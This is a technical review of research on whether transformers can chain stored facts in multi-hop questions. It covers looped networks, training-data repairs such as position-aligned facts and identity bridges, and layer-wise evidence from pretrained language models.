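A looped network can get more depth by running its block more times, even after training. Kohli and colleagues trained 4-layer blocks with a similar curriculum, adding longer chains only when accuracy reached 95%. Networks trained with six passes learned chains of up to 13 hops, and those trained with eight learned chains of up to 16. With extra passes at test time, they reached 17 and 24 hops, respectively. Extra passes helped only networks trained with more than four passes. Ordinary networks with up to 24 layers didn't extend to longer chains.

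In an earlier version of this experiment, the network seemed to succeed at 80 hops, but it was using a shortcut. In a random graph, a relation can lead from several entities to the same one, so the number of possible answers shrinks with each hop until the last few relations nearly determine the result. Kohli and colleagues removed the shortcut by making every relation a permutation, which never leads from two entities to the same one.

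The score of the correct answer relative to its nearest rival rose with each pass, peaked and then declined, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. The peak was lower for longer chains. Varying the number of passes at random during training slowed the decline. They also let the network stop once its prediction had stopped changing and its confidence was high. They required both because a prediction could stop changing while confidence was still low.

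All of these long chains used ID facts. The closest test of longer chains with OOD facts is a three-hop version of Fu and colleagues' task. Training included three-hop chains from the ID graph. DiscoLoop answered about 65% of the three-hop OOD questions correctly, and the plain loop almost none.

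## Can the training data repair it without changing the network?

An ordinary transformer could chain OOD facts if its upper layers held a copy of each one. Training on chains that end with those facts would put the copies there, but then the facts would no longer be OOD. Adding more chains of ID facts doesn't help, since Wang and colleagues' networks still failed on OOD chains at φ = 18.0.

Two other kinds of training example have worked, at least on small datasets. One puts each atomic fact in the second-hop position, and the other trains the network to map each bridge entity to itself. Neither uses an OOD fact in a chain.

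### Showing each fact in second position

Venuto and Venuto trained an ordinary 8-layer network on every atomic fact in two formats, the usual one and one that begins with a placeholder token. The placeholder is always the same token and doesn't count towards the training loss. It only moves the fact one position to the right.

| Example | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
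| Ordinary atomic fact | Elif | landlord | | Boris |
| Position-aligned fact | placeholder | Elif | landlord | Boris |
| Two-hop query | Clara | teacher | landlord | Boris |

In the two-hop query, the network works out at position 2 that Clara's teacher is Elif, then has to look up Elif's landlord at position 3. The position-aligned fact puts the tokens "Elif" and "landlord" at those same positions. This matters because a GPT-2-style network adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector, so the first layer receives a different vector for "landlord" at position 3 than at position 2.

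The main experiments used the small graph, which has 200 entities, 20 relations and 4,000 atomic facts (3,800 ID and 200 OOD). At φ = 12.6, that gives 47,880 training chains, about two thirds of the possible ID chains. The new format adds 4,000 examples, one for each fact.

With these examples, the network learned to chain OOD facts. Its accuracy on the OOD test set rose late, as in grokking, and eventually reached 100%, whereas it stayed near zero without them. A graph of this size has only about 200 OOD chains, but that is enough to distinguish 100% accuracy from near zero.

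On the full graph of 2,000 entities, OOD accuracy began to rise much later and was still incomplete when training ended. Venuto and Venuto expect it to become complete eventually, but they lacked the computing power to check. They trained for the same number of steps on both graphs. If φ was also the same, the full graph had ten times as many examples, so the network made only a tenth as many passes through them. Wang and colleagues had found that the delay before ID generalization stays roughly constant when measured in passes, so a slow start would be expected.

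Venuto and Venuto point to density instead. Every entity has all 20 relations in the small graph, but only 20 out of 200 in the full graph. Both explanations are plausible, and a longer run on the full graph would help distinguish them.

### Taking parts of the data away

Venuto and Venuto then removed one part of the training data at a time.

| Training data | 200 entities | 2,000 entities |
|---|---|---|
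| Both formats for all facts, plus ID chains | complete OOD success | incomplete OOD success |
| No ID facts in the new format | OOD failure | OOD failure |
| Only some OOD facts in the new format | partial OOD success | OOD failure |
| No two-hop examples | ID and OOD failure | not tested |

Without the ID facts in the new format, the network was still trained on every OOD fact in second position but couldn't use it in a chain, so position alone is not enough. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the ID facts provide a link because they appear in both the new format and training chains. The OOD facts share only the format with them, but that may be enough for the network to process both in the same way.

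The partial success in the third row suggests that the network must be trained on each OOD fact in the new format before it can use that fact as a second hop. If so, accuracy on OOD chains should roughly equal the share of OOD facts included in that format. Venuto and Venuto give only an overall accuracy curve, so it isn't clear whether all the successes used included facts. They also caution that the failure on the full graph might be another delay.

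The network has to learn the chaining rule from ID chains, and the new format then makes more facts available to it. In the last row, with the new format but no two-hop examples, the network couldn't chain even ID facts.

### Where does the repaired network keep the facts?

Venuto and Venuto report no circuit analysis, so nobody knows where their network stores the OOD facts. By the layer argument, the network must have a usable copy of each fact after the layer where it finds the bridge. But the new format doesn't obviously require such a copy, because the token "Elif" enters at the first layer and the lower layers could look up the landlord straight away.

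The network may answer position-aligned facts with the lookup it built for chains. Its upper layers already combine an entity at position 2 with a relation at position 3, and they store the ID facts. If the lower layers pass "Elif" upwards, the upper layers can answer ID facts in the new format without storing anything extra. Training on OOD facts in that format would then store them in the upper layers too, where chains can use them. This would also explain why the repair fails without the ID facts, since nothing would then link the new format to the upper layers.

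This is only a conjecture, because the lower layers could reuse their own copies just as easily. The attention-blocking test that Zhang and colleagues ran on an unmodified network could help settle it. If blocking attention from position 3 to position 2 in the upper layers destroyed accuracy on position-aligned facts, the network would have to be looking up those facts in the upper layers.

The repair may also depend on how a network represents position. Many newer language models encode the distance between tokens instead of giving each position its own vector. "Elif" and "landlord" are next to each other in both formats, so adding a placeholder would change much less in such a model. Venuto and Venuto tested only the GPT-2 design.

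### Training each bridge to map to itself

A network that has learned only single facts fails when its own computed state for a bridge entity replaces that entity's token. In *Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) tried to correct this mismatch by adding one training example for each bridge entity: given "Boris", answer "Boris". They call these examples an identity bridge.

Lin and colleagues' dataset is much simpler than the random graph. It has separate sets of entities for the starts of chains (subjects), the bridges and the answers (objects). There are N subjects, N objects, C first-hop relations and one second-hop relation. Each subject leads to C bridges, one for each first-hop relation, and each bridge leads to one object. A subject therefore has C possible answers, and Lin and colleagues call C the complexity of the dataset.

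In the main experiments, the training data included no chains, so every two-hop query was out of distribution (OOD). With C = 1, a standard GPT-2-style network answered nearly all of these queries correctly when it was trained on the identity examples, but failed completely without those examples.

### Why the identity examples help

To explain this, Lin and colleagues studied a simplified model that adds up the vectors of the input tokens and multiplies the sum by one matrix:

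scores = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T) · W_proj

Here e₁ to e_T are the vectors of the tokens in the query. Multiplying the whole table of token vectors E by W_proj gives the logit matrix W = E · W_proj, in which each row lists the scores that one input token contributes to every possible answer. For "Anna, teacher, landlord", the model just adds three rows:

scores = W[Anna] + W[teacher] + W[landlord]

In the trained model, the relation rows mostly select a type of answer. "Teacher" raises the scores of all bridges and lowers those of all objects, and "landlord" does the opposite. So the model can pick Clara over the other objects only if Anna's row gives Clara a higher score. No training example with "Anna" in the query has an object as its answer, so that higher score has to come from somewhere else.

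It comes from the way training chooses among solutions that fit the data. In the long run, training tends towards small weights that still give each correct answer a fixed lead over its rivals. For a product of two matrices, this means a low nuclear norm:

‖W‖* = σ₁ + σ₂ + …

The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure how much each independent pattern contributes to the matrix. Keeping their sum, the nuclear norm, low therefore favours matrices whose rows combine the same few patterns.

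A small example shows the effect. Suppose that the rows for Anna and Boris contain these scores:

| | Score for Boris | Score for Clara |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's row | 1 | x |
| Boris's row | 2 | 1 |

The 1 in Anna's row comes from the fact that her teacher is Boris, and the 1 in Boris's row from the fact that his landlord is Clara. The identity example requires "Boris" alone to produce "Boris", so that score must be higher than Clara's, here by 1. Training leaves x free. The nuclear norm of this table is

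√(6 + x² + 2|1 − 2x|)

which is 2.83 at x = 0, 3 at x = 1 and lowest at x = 0.5, where it is 2.5. At that point, Anna's row is exactly half of Boris's row, so the two share one pattern. The cheapest solution therefore gives Clara a positive score in Anna's row. Without the identity example, Boris's row doesn't need a score for Boris. If that score is 0, the norm is lowest at x = 0, and Anna's row contains no hint of Clara.

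Lin and colleagues prove both cases for C = 1, under a technical assumption about the form of the best solution. With identity examples and a large enough N, the correct object outscores every other answer on every two-hop query (Theorem 1). Without identity examples, some wrong answer always outscores the correct object (Theorem 2). In the proof, that wrong answer is the bridge, so the model would answer "Boris" when asked for Anna's teacher's landlord.

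### A shortcut around the bridge

The simplified model succeeds without a second lookup. It links Anna directly to Clara, which is enough when C = 1 because each subject has only one possible answer. With more first-hop relations, the same subject has several possible answers, and the model must use the relation to choose the correct one. A model that ignored the relation would be right one time in C, or 50% of the time at C = 2 and 11% at C = 9.

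Accuracy did fall as C rose from 1 to 9, though Lin and colleagues plot the decline without giving exact figures. The standard GPT-2-style network's accuracy fell along with the simplified model's, so they conclude that standard transformers also tend to learn a direct link from subject to answer instead of reasoning step by step. Three more recent transformer designs showed the same decline.

They slowed it either by starting training from smaller random weights or by using stronger weight decay. Both methods strengthen the bias toward shared patterns, and both substantially improved accuracy on the harder datasets. The smaller initial weights have a standard deviation of d^(−γ) for a matrix with d inputs, with γ above 0.5. For d = 768 and γ = 1, this is 0.0013, compared with GPT-2's usual 0.02. With these weights, the network's accuracy stayed above 1/C, so its answers must have depended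 at least partly on the first relation.

This network may have learned something closer to real chaining. Lin and colleagues plotted its hidden states in two dimensions with t-SNE and found that the states for a subject and its first relation moved towards the state for the bridge. Standard training didn't produce this alignment. At C = 2, accuracy on two-hop queries rose as the states aligned. The plots suggest chaining, but t-SNE can distort distances, and similar states don't prove that the network uses the bridge to find the answer.

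In the simplified model, identity examples for both bridges were not enough to link the first entity to the last in a chain of three facts. The model succeeded only when training also included two-hop chains for the first two facts and for the last two.

### Chaining as analogy

*Feature Resemblance* proves a similar result for what gradient descent does within a limited number of steps, whereas Lin and colleagues' theorems describe the solution that training should eventually approach. Its model has one attention layer followed by a linear layer, and the proofs assume the two layers are trained one after the other.

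The training data contain N first-hop facts, N second-hop facts and N identity examples. The second-hop facts appear least often. Training then reaches a point where the model makes no errors on the two-hop test (Theorem 4). Without the identity examples, the error stays at 1 − 1/N, which is no better than guessing among N answers (Theorem 5).

The proofs trace the difference to the vectors for Anna and Boris. With identity examples, the attention layer maps these vectors in nearly the same direction, so whatever the model learns about Boris also applies to Anna. Without them, the vectors remain almost at right angles. Experiments with ordinary training agree:

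| Network | Identity examples? | Cosine similarity | Two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | yes | 0.91 | 100% |
| One layer | no | 0.01 | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 | yes | 0.96 | 99.7% |
| GPT-2 | no | 0.02 | 0% |

However, the two-hop test leaves out the first relation. The query is "Anna, landlord", and the model has to answer "Clara". In the toy world, Clara is the landlord of Anna's teacher, Boris, and nothing is known about Anna's own landlord. The study calls this reasoning by analogy, because Anna resembles Boris and so gets his landlord too. The drawback of chaining facts this way is that the link that answers the two-hop question would also produce a false atomic fact.

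The order of training also matters. In the study's experiments on analogies, GPT-2 succeeded 100% of the time when it learned which entities were alike before it learned the property to transfer, but only 0.7% of the time in the reverse order. If this carries over to chaining, adding identity examples would not help a network that has already learned both facts.

### The identity bridge on a random graph

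Venuto and Venuto also tried identity examples on their small graph, again without any training chains. The network fitted its training data almost perfectly but scored zero on both ID and OOD chains. They call the test an adaptation of the method, not an exact reproduction.

The failure is unsurprising if the identity bridge mainly creates shortcuts. On this graph, each entity has 400 two-hop questions with about 170 different answers, so the complexity by Lin and colleagues' definition is about 170, far above the maximum of 9 in their experiments. Even a network that used the entity and the second relation, ignoring only the first relation, would have about 20 answers to choose from and score around 5%.

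This test also doesn't show whether identity examples would help a network that trains on ID chains too. Training on both could help distinguish between the two explanations for the second-hop failure. Identity examples might bring the computed bridge state closer to the token's own state, but they don't mention Elif's landlord, so they wouldn't put a copy of that fact in the upper layers. If OOD chains still failed once the states matched, the missing copy would be the more likely cause.

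### Does the architecture rule out OOD chaining?

Zhang and Chen sum up the layer argument by saying that in an ordinary transformer, the second hop "needs its own copy of each fact". Some ordinary transformers can still chain OOD facts. Venuto and Venuto's network does, and the network that Zhang and colleagues repaired by training its upper layers on hidden states does to a substantial degree. That network's original training took 263 hours, and the repair took less than one.

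The identity bridge is much weaker evidence against an architectural limit. With C = 1, the network can treat Anna almost as if she were Boris from the first layer on, so it needs only one lookup. The layer argument gives no reason to expect this to fail.

Venuto and Venuto conclude that the gap is not a fundamental limitation of the architecture. They are right that the network can learn to close it, but the architecture still determines what training data this requires. Training on an OOD fact only in the usual format can be enough for a looped network, but it doesn't seem to be enough even for the repaired network.

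Zhang and Chen's 8-layer network failed on out-of-distribution (OOD) chains, but nothing in its training data encouraged copies in the upper layers. Venuto and Venuto's network has the same design limitation and still succeeds, so the right training data can compensate for it.

The repair is easy when the facts are already in a list. The full graph would need 40,000 position-aligned examples, compared with about 800,000 possible chains, and writing an example doesn't require knowing which other facts it connects to. Real-world text rarely has such a regular form. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports that nine ways of augmenting natural-language training data all left two-hop accuracy at chance for people held out of the training chains.

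## Do language models trained on text show the same pattern?

The synthetic networks trained only on facts written as a few tokens each. Language models learn the same fact from many wordings, mixed in with unrelated text. Experiments closer to this situation give researchers less control over which combinations of facts appear in a model's training data.

### Invented biographies in English

In the most controlled of these experiments, *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Llama-style networks from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person has six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. A two-hop question might ask where Marcus Halloway's friend was born, with the friend, Delia Crane, as the bridge.

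Half of the people, the exposed group, can appear in chains during pretraining, while the held-out half appear only in ordinary biographies. Each person's friends and enemies come from that person's half, so a held-out person is never the head, bridge or answer of a training chain. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the networks to answer questions about three quarters of the exposed people, then tested the networks on the remaining exposed people and on the held-out people.

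With no chains in pretraining, GPT-2 answered 97% of single-fact questions about held-out people but only about 1% of two-hop questions. Larger versions, with up to 774 million weights, did no better. Karmim and colleagues then tried nine additions to the pretraining text, including these:

| Added text | Example | Exposed people, two-hop | Held-out people, two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences without the bridge | Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford | 54% | 1% |
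| Sentences with the bridge | Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford | 2% | 2% |
| Structured records without the bridge | Marcus Halloway, friend's birth city, Ashford | 71% | 1% |
| Sentences and records, with and without the bridge | | 76% | 1% |

The layer argument can explain why sentences that name the bridge didn't help. The name "Delia Crane" enters the network as text, so the lower layers can look up her birthplace and nothing trains the upper layers to look it up. Karmim and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that only the sentences without the bridge resemble the test questions.

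The 76% is weaker evidence of chaining than it looks, because the added sentences state two-hop answers outright and the network may have memorized many of them. When it answered both single-fact questions correctly, it got the two-hop question right only 60% of the time, which is below its overall score. Every format that raised two-hop accuracy showed the same pattern. A network that chains facts should do better when it knows both. These figures support Karmim and colleagues' suggestion that the added text creates associations for particular people and doesn't teach a reusable procedure.

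The failure on held-out people is much more convincing. In one case, a Llama-style network answered 99% of single-fact questions about them but 1% of two-hop questions. The experiment can't show which hop fails, because both hops always involve held-out people (OO queries, in the notation of the synthetic studies). The synthetic results predict that the network could answer a two-hop question that starts with a held-out person if that person's friend were exposed, but the design rules out such friendships.

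It also can't distinguish a missing copy of the second fact from a bridge the model can't read, because no held-out person served as a bridge in training.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that implicit reasoning requires exposure to chains in pretraining. That's too strong as a general claim, since Venuto and Venuto got an ordinary transformer to chain facts it had never seen in a chain. None of the nine additions presented single facts in the second-hop position, as Venuto and Venuto did.

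### Real facts at a higher ratio

Abramov and colleagues added facts to their Wikipedia-based questions, which raised φ well above 3.6, the value at which Wang and colleagues had seen slow generalization.

| | Comparison | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic and inferred facts before | 120 and 60 | 200 and 100 |
| Atomic and inferred facts after | 1,000 and 8,000 | 800 and 5,000 |
| φ after | 8 | 6.25 |
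| ID accuracy after training | 100% | 93% |
| OOD accuracy after training | 96% | 7% |

The accuracy of up to 95–100% reported in the abstract is for the comparison task only. Averaged over both tasks, OOD accuracy was 52%. As with invented facts, the higher ratio made the network good at unseen ID chains but barely improved its accuracy on OOD chains.

Abramov and colleagues attribute some of the composition errors to inconsistent answers in the original data. For example, the expected answer to a nationality question may be "English" in one case and "France" in another. But this inconsistency would also affect ID chains, so it can't account for a gap of 86 percentage points.

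These scores come from facts written as short triples. When the network trained on full Wikipedia paragraphs instead, it took longer to learn the comparison task and improved only modestly on OOD questions. Ordinary language models learn from prose, so this result matters for the wider claim about comparison. The network also trained only on this small dataset, which makes it closer to the networks trained on synthetic data than to a general language model.

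### Teaching invented facts to a pretrained model

A model already trained on a lot of text might be better at using new facts. Balesni and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts.

The models failed to chain two invented facts, but they could chain an invented fact with a real one from pretraining. For example, the invented fact might be a fictional person's favourite programming language, and the real fact might be something about that language.

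This is what the synthetic account predicts if pretraining has already made the real fact available as a second hop. A well-known fact about a programming language has probably helped the model predict many texts that refer to the language indirectly. But nobody knows how often that happened, so the result fits the account without testing it. Models also often fail at this, and those that Shi fine-tuned on changed facts answered only about 30% of such questions.

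### Do bridges arrive too late?

In 2024, Biran and colleagues looked for the two lookups inside six pretrained models. They used Patchscopes, a tool that takes a hidden state from the question and inserts it into an unrelated prompt that leads the model to describe whatever entity the state encodes. If the state from "the performer of Imagine" makes the model write about John Lennon, the state contains the bridge in a form the model can use to generate text.

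They found the bridge at the end of the first hop in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly in the early layers. The answer usually became readable at the last position several layers later. These models were trained on ordinary text, and the order matches that of the synthetic composition circuit.

Biran and colleagues suggested that two-hop questions fail when the first lookup finishes too late, leaving only layers that don't store the second fact. To test this, they devised back-patching, in which they recorded a hidden state from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer and let the model continue. This sends the state through some layers again, much as a looped transformer does. The table gives the results for states at the end of the first hop. In all the failures, the model knew both facts.

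| Model | Layers | Average layer of bridge, correct answers | Average layer of bridge, failures | Failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% |

The recovered cases suggest that the model stored the second fact somewhere it could reach on another pass, and that its early layers can often use a state from a later layer. The plain looped network in Fu and colleagues' experiment could rarely use such a state on OOD chains.

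However, Biran and colleagues used a generous criterion for the percentages. They counted a failure as recovered if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some recoveries may be luck. They also say that back-patching isn't yet a practical method, because nobody knows in advance which pair to use.

The evidence that the bridge appears late in failures is also mixed. It appeared clearly later in failures than in successes for LLaMA 3 8B, but slightly earlier for LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B. Pythia 6.9B also had the highest recovery rate, so a late bridge can't be the main reason back-patching helped it. Zhang and colleagues conclude instead from this and similar work that the upper layers often don't use a bridge even when the model has retrieved it correctly.

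### Answers that appear before the bridge

If a model works through a chain one fact at a time, each bridge should become readable before the answer that depends on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using Patchscopes on GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B with questions of two to four hops.

Two-hop questions followed the expected order. In Llama 3, the bridge first became readable at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1. But on four-hop questions, the answer became readable at layer 4.2, before the first bridge at layer 5.6. The reversal was less complete in GPT-J, where the answer to a four-hop question became readable at layer 9.5 on average, after the first bridge at layer 5.4.

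Liu and colleagues propose that a model's early layers recall many entities that fit the words of such a question, including possible answers, and that attention in the deeper layers then picks one, so the model doesn't solve the question strictly in order. They compare the early layers' recall at the end of the question to intuition.

To test whether this early recall matters, they replaced states with versions from a run in which they had added noise to the subject's name. In GPT-J, replacing early states at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing states at the subject did. In Llama 3, the stronger model, the last few tokens mattered much less than the subject. So the early signal seems to influence answers mainly in the weaker model.

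A less interesting explanation for the reversal is the shortcut that Kohli and colleagues found in long chains. If the answers to real four-hop questions often come from a small set of countries or languages, a model could guess the answer early without using any bridge. Liu and colleagues analysed questions for which the model knew each individual fact and got the final answer right, but this doesn't rule out such guesses.

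The results are therefore consistent with the two-stage circuit for two-hop questions. But they show that the circuit can't simply be extended to longer questions about real facts, even though synthetic networks retrieved the bridges of longer chains in order.

### A direct link from subject to answer

Lin and colleagues argued that synthetic networks trained with identity examples often learn a direct link from the subject to the answer. They looked for two signs of such a link in pretrained models.

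The first question was whether ordinary pretraining already supplies something like the identity examples. When asked to repeat the name of a bridge entity, checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open language model, did so with consistently high accuracy. This shows that the models can copy a name from the prompt, but not that they treat a bridge they have worked out themselves as equivalent to its name, which two-hop questions require.

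For the other test, they fine-tuned models on single facts and then gave them two-hop questions with the first relation missing. A question about the birthplace of a novel's author became "the novel was born in the city of". The probability of the correct city rose after fine-tuning, and it rose more when the model could now answer the full question than when it still got it wrong. They report the same pattern on MuSiQue, another set of multi-hop questions.

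Lin and colleagues interpret this as a direct link between the novel and the city, but a model that chains facts could produce the same result. Only a person can be born in a city, and the obvious person connected with a novel is its author, so the model could fill in the missing relation, then look up the author and the author's birthplace. The association would be stronger evidence for a shortcut if it remained after filtering the questions as Biran and colleagues did.

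### How well do recent models do without written reasoning?

Scores on questions about real facts mean little unless the questions rule out memorized answers, such as a direct link from "Imagine" to "Yoko Ono". In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues rule these out by excluding questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

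Another way is to chain facts that no ordinary text would connect, for example by asking which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. On a set of such questions, always giving the commonest answer scores under 5%. These are the scores of three models that had to answer immediately:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
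| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model tested scored at or near chance on four hops. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so the test supplied the beginning of its answer and marked any response that came with reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some hidden reasoning went unnoticed. The newest model in the table dates from late 2025, and the leading models of December 2026 probably do better.

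The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, which contains no information about the question. Without it, the two-hop scores fell to 46% for Gemini 3 Pro and 17% for Opus 4. Filler gives the model more positions to compute at but no more layers, so the layer argument doesn't explain why it helps. The extra positions may give the model several chances to carry out the same lookups.

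A large model that scores 60% can combine facts it has almost certainly never seen combined, but this doesn't show that it generalizes systematically in the sense of the synthetic experiments. The fact that a certain element has atomic number 86 may well have been a second hop in other training text, in which case the question resembles an unseen in-distribution chain. Excluding memorized answers controls for whether the model has seen the facts combined, but not for how it has used each fact before.

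Smaller models can struggle even when the facts are in the prompt. In a test from *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt gives three people's birth years and links each of three other people to one of them by stating that the two were born in the same year. The model then has to complete a sentence with the birth year of one of the other three. Random guessing scores 33.3%. Transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of public text, scored only about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. The same models scored at least 99.1% without background text when the prompt stated the year directly.

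A missing copy of the facts in the upper layers can't explain this failure, because every layer can attend to the prompt. Ordinary pretraining at this scale seems to teach little chaining of any kind. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, answered every two- and three-hop question correctly when the prompt included tables of all the facts and both the tables and the question were repeated.

### Parallel lookups in large models

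The closest evidence on comparison in large models comes from addition. To add two people's ages at death, a model needs two lookups, which can happen in parallel, and then an addition that requires no further stored fact about either person. In a harder version, the model must name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, which takes another lookup after the addition.

| Model | Sum of two facts | Element with that atomic number |
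|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.0% | 36.0% |

Matching an atomic number to an element is easy on its own. Opus 4.5 correctly answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions in the multi-hop test. The large drop therefore comes from having to do that lookup after another computation, as the contrast between comparison and composition would predict. The harder set of questions also left out atomic numbers as facts to add, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

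However, this test involves addition rather than comparison, and it uses well-known facts whose training history is unknown. It shows that parallel lookups are easier than sequential ones, but it can't show that a large model can compare facts it has never compared before.

### Which parts of the synthetic account carry over?

| Part of the account | Evidence from text and real facts | Status |
|---|---|---|
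| Facts that were never used in a chain can't be chained | Held-out people score about 1%, and pretrained models fail to chain two invented facts | Supported |
| The second hop is the one that fails | The held-out people lack exposure in both hops | Untested |
| The model finds the bridge first and the answer later | True on average for two hops, but not always for longer chains | Partly supported |
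| The upper layers lack a copy of the second fact | Back-patching recovers many failures, though it allows many attempts | Weakly supported |
| Chaining appears long after memorization | None of the tests on pretrained models followed this during pretraining | Untested |
| Comparison works on facts that were never compared | 96% in one small network trained on short triples | Untested in pretrained models |

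Testing the remaining parts of the pattern requires knowing how each fact appeared in a model's training text. That is impossible for most commercial models, but OLMo 2's training text is public. Researchers could search it for obscure facts that appear only as plain statements, then test whether the model can use each one as a first hop, as a second hop and in a comparison. If the synthetic results carry over, the model should fail mainly when the fact is the second hop.
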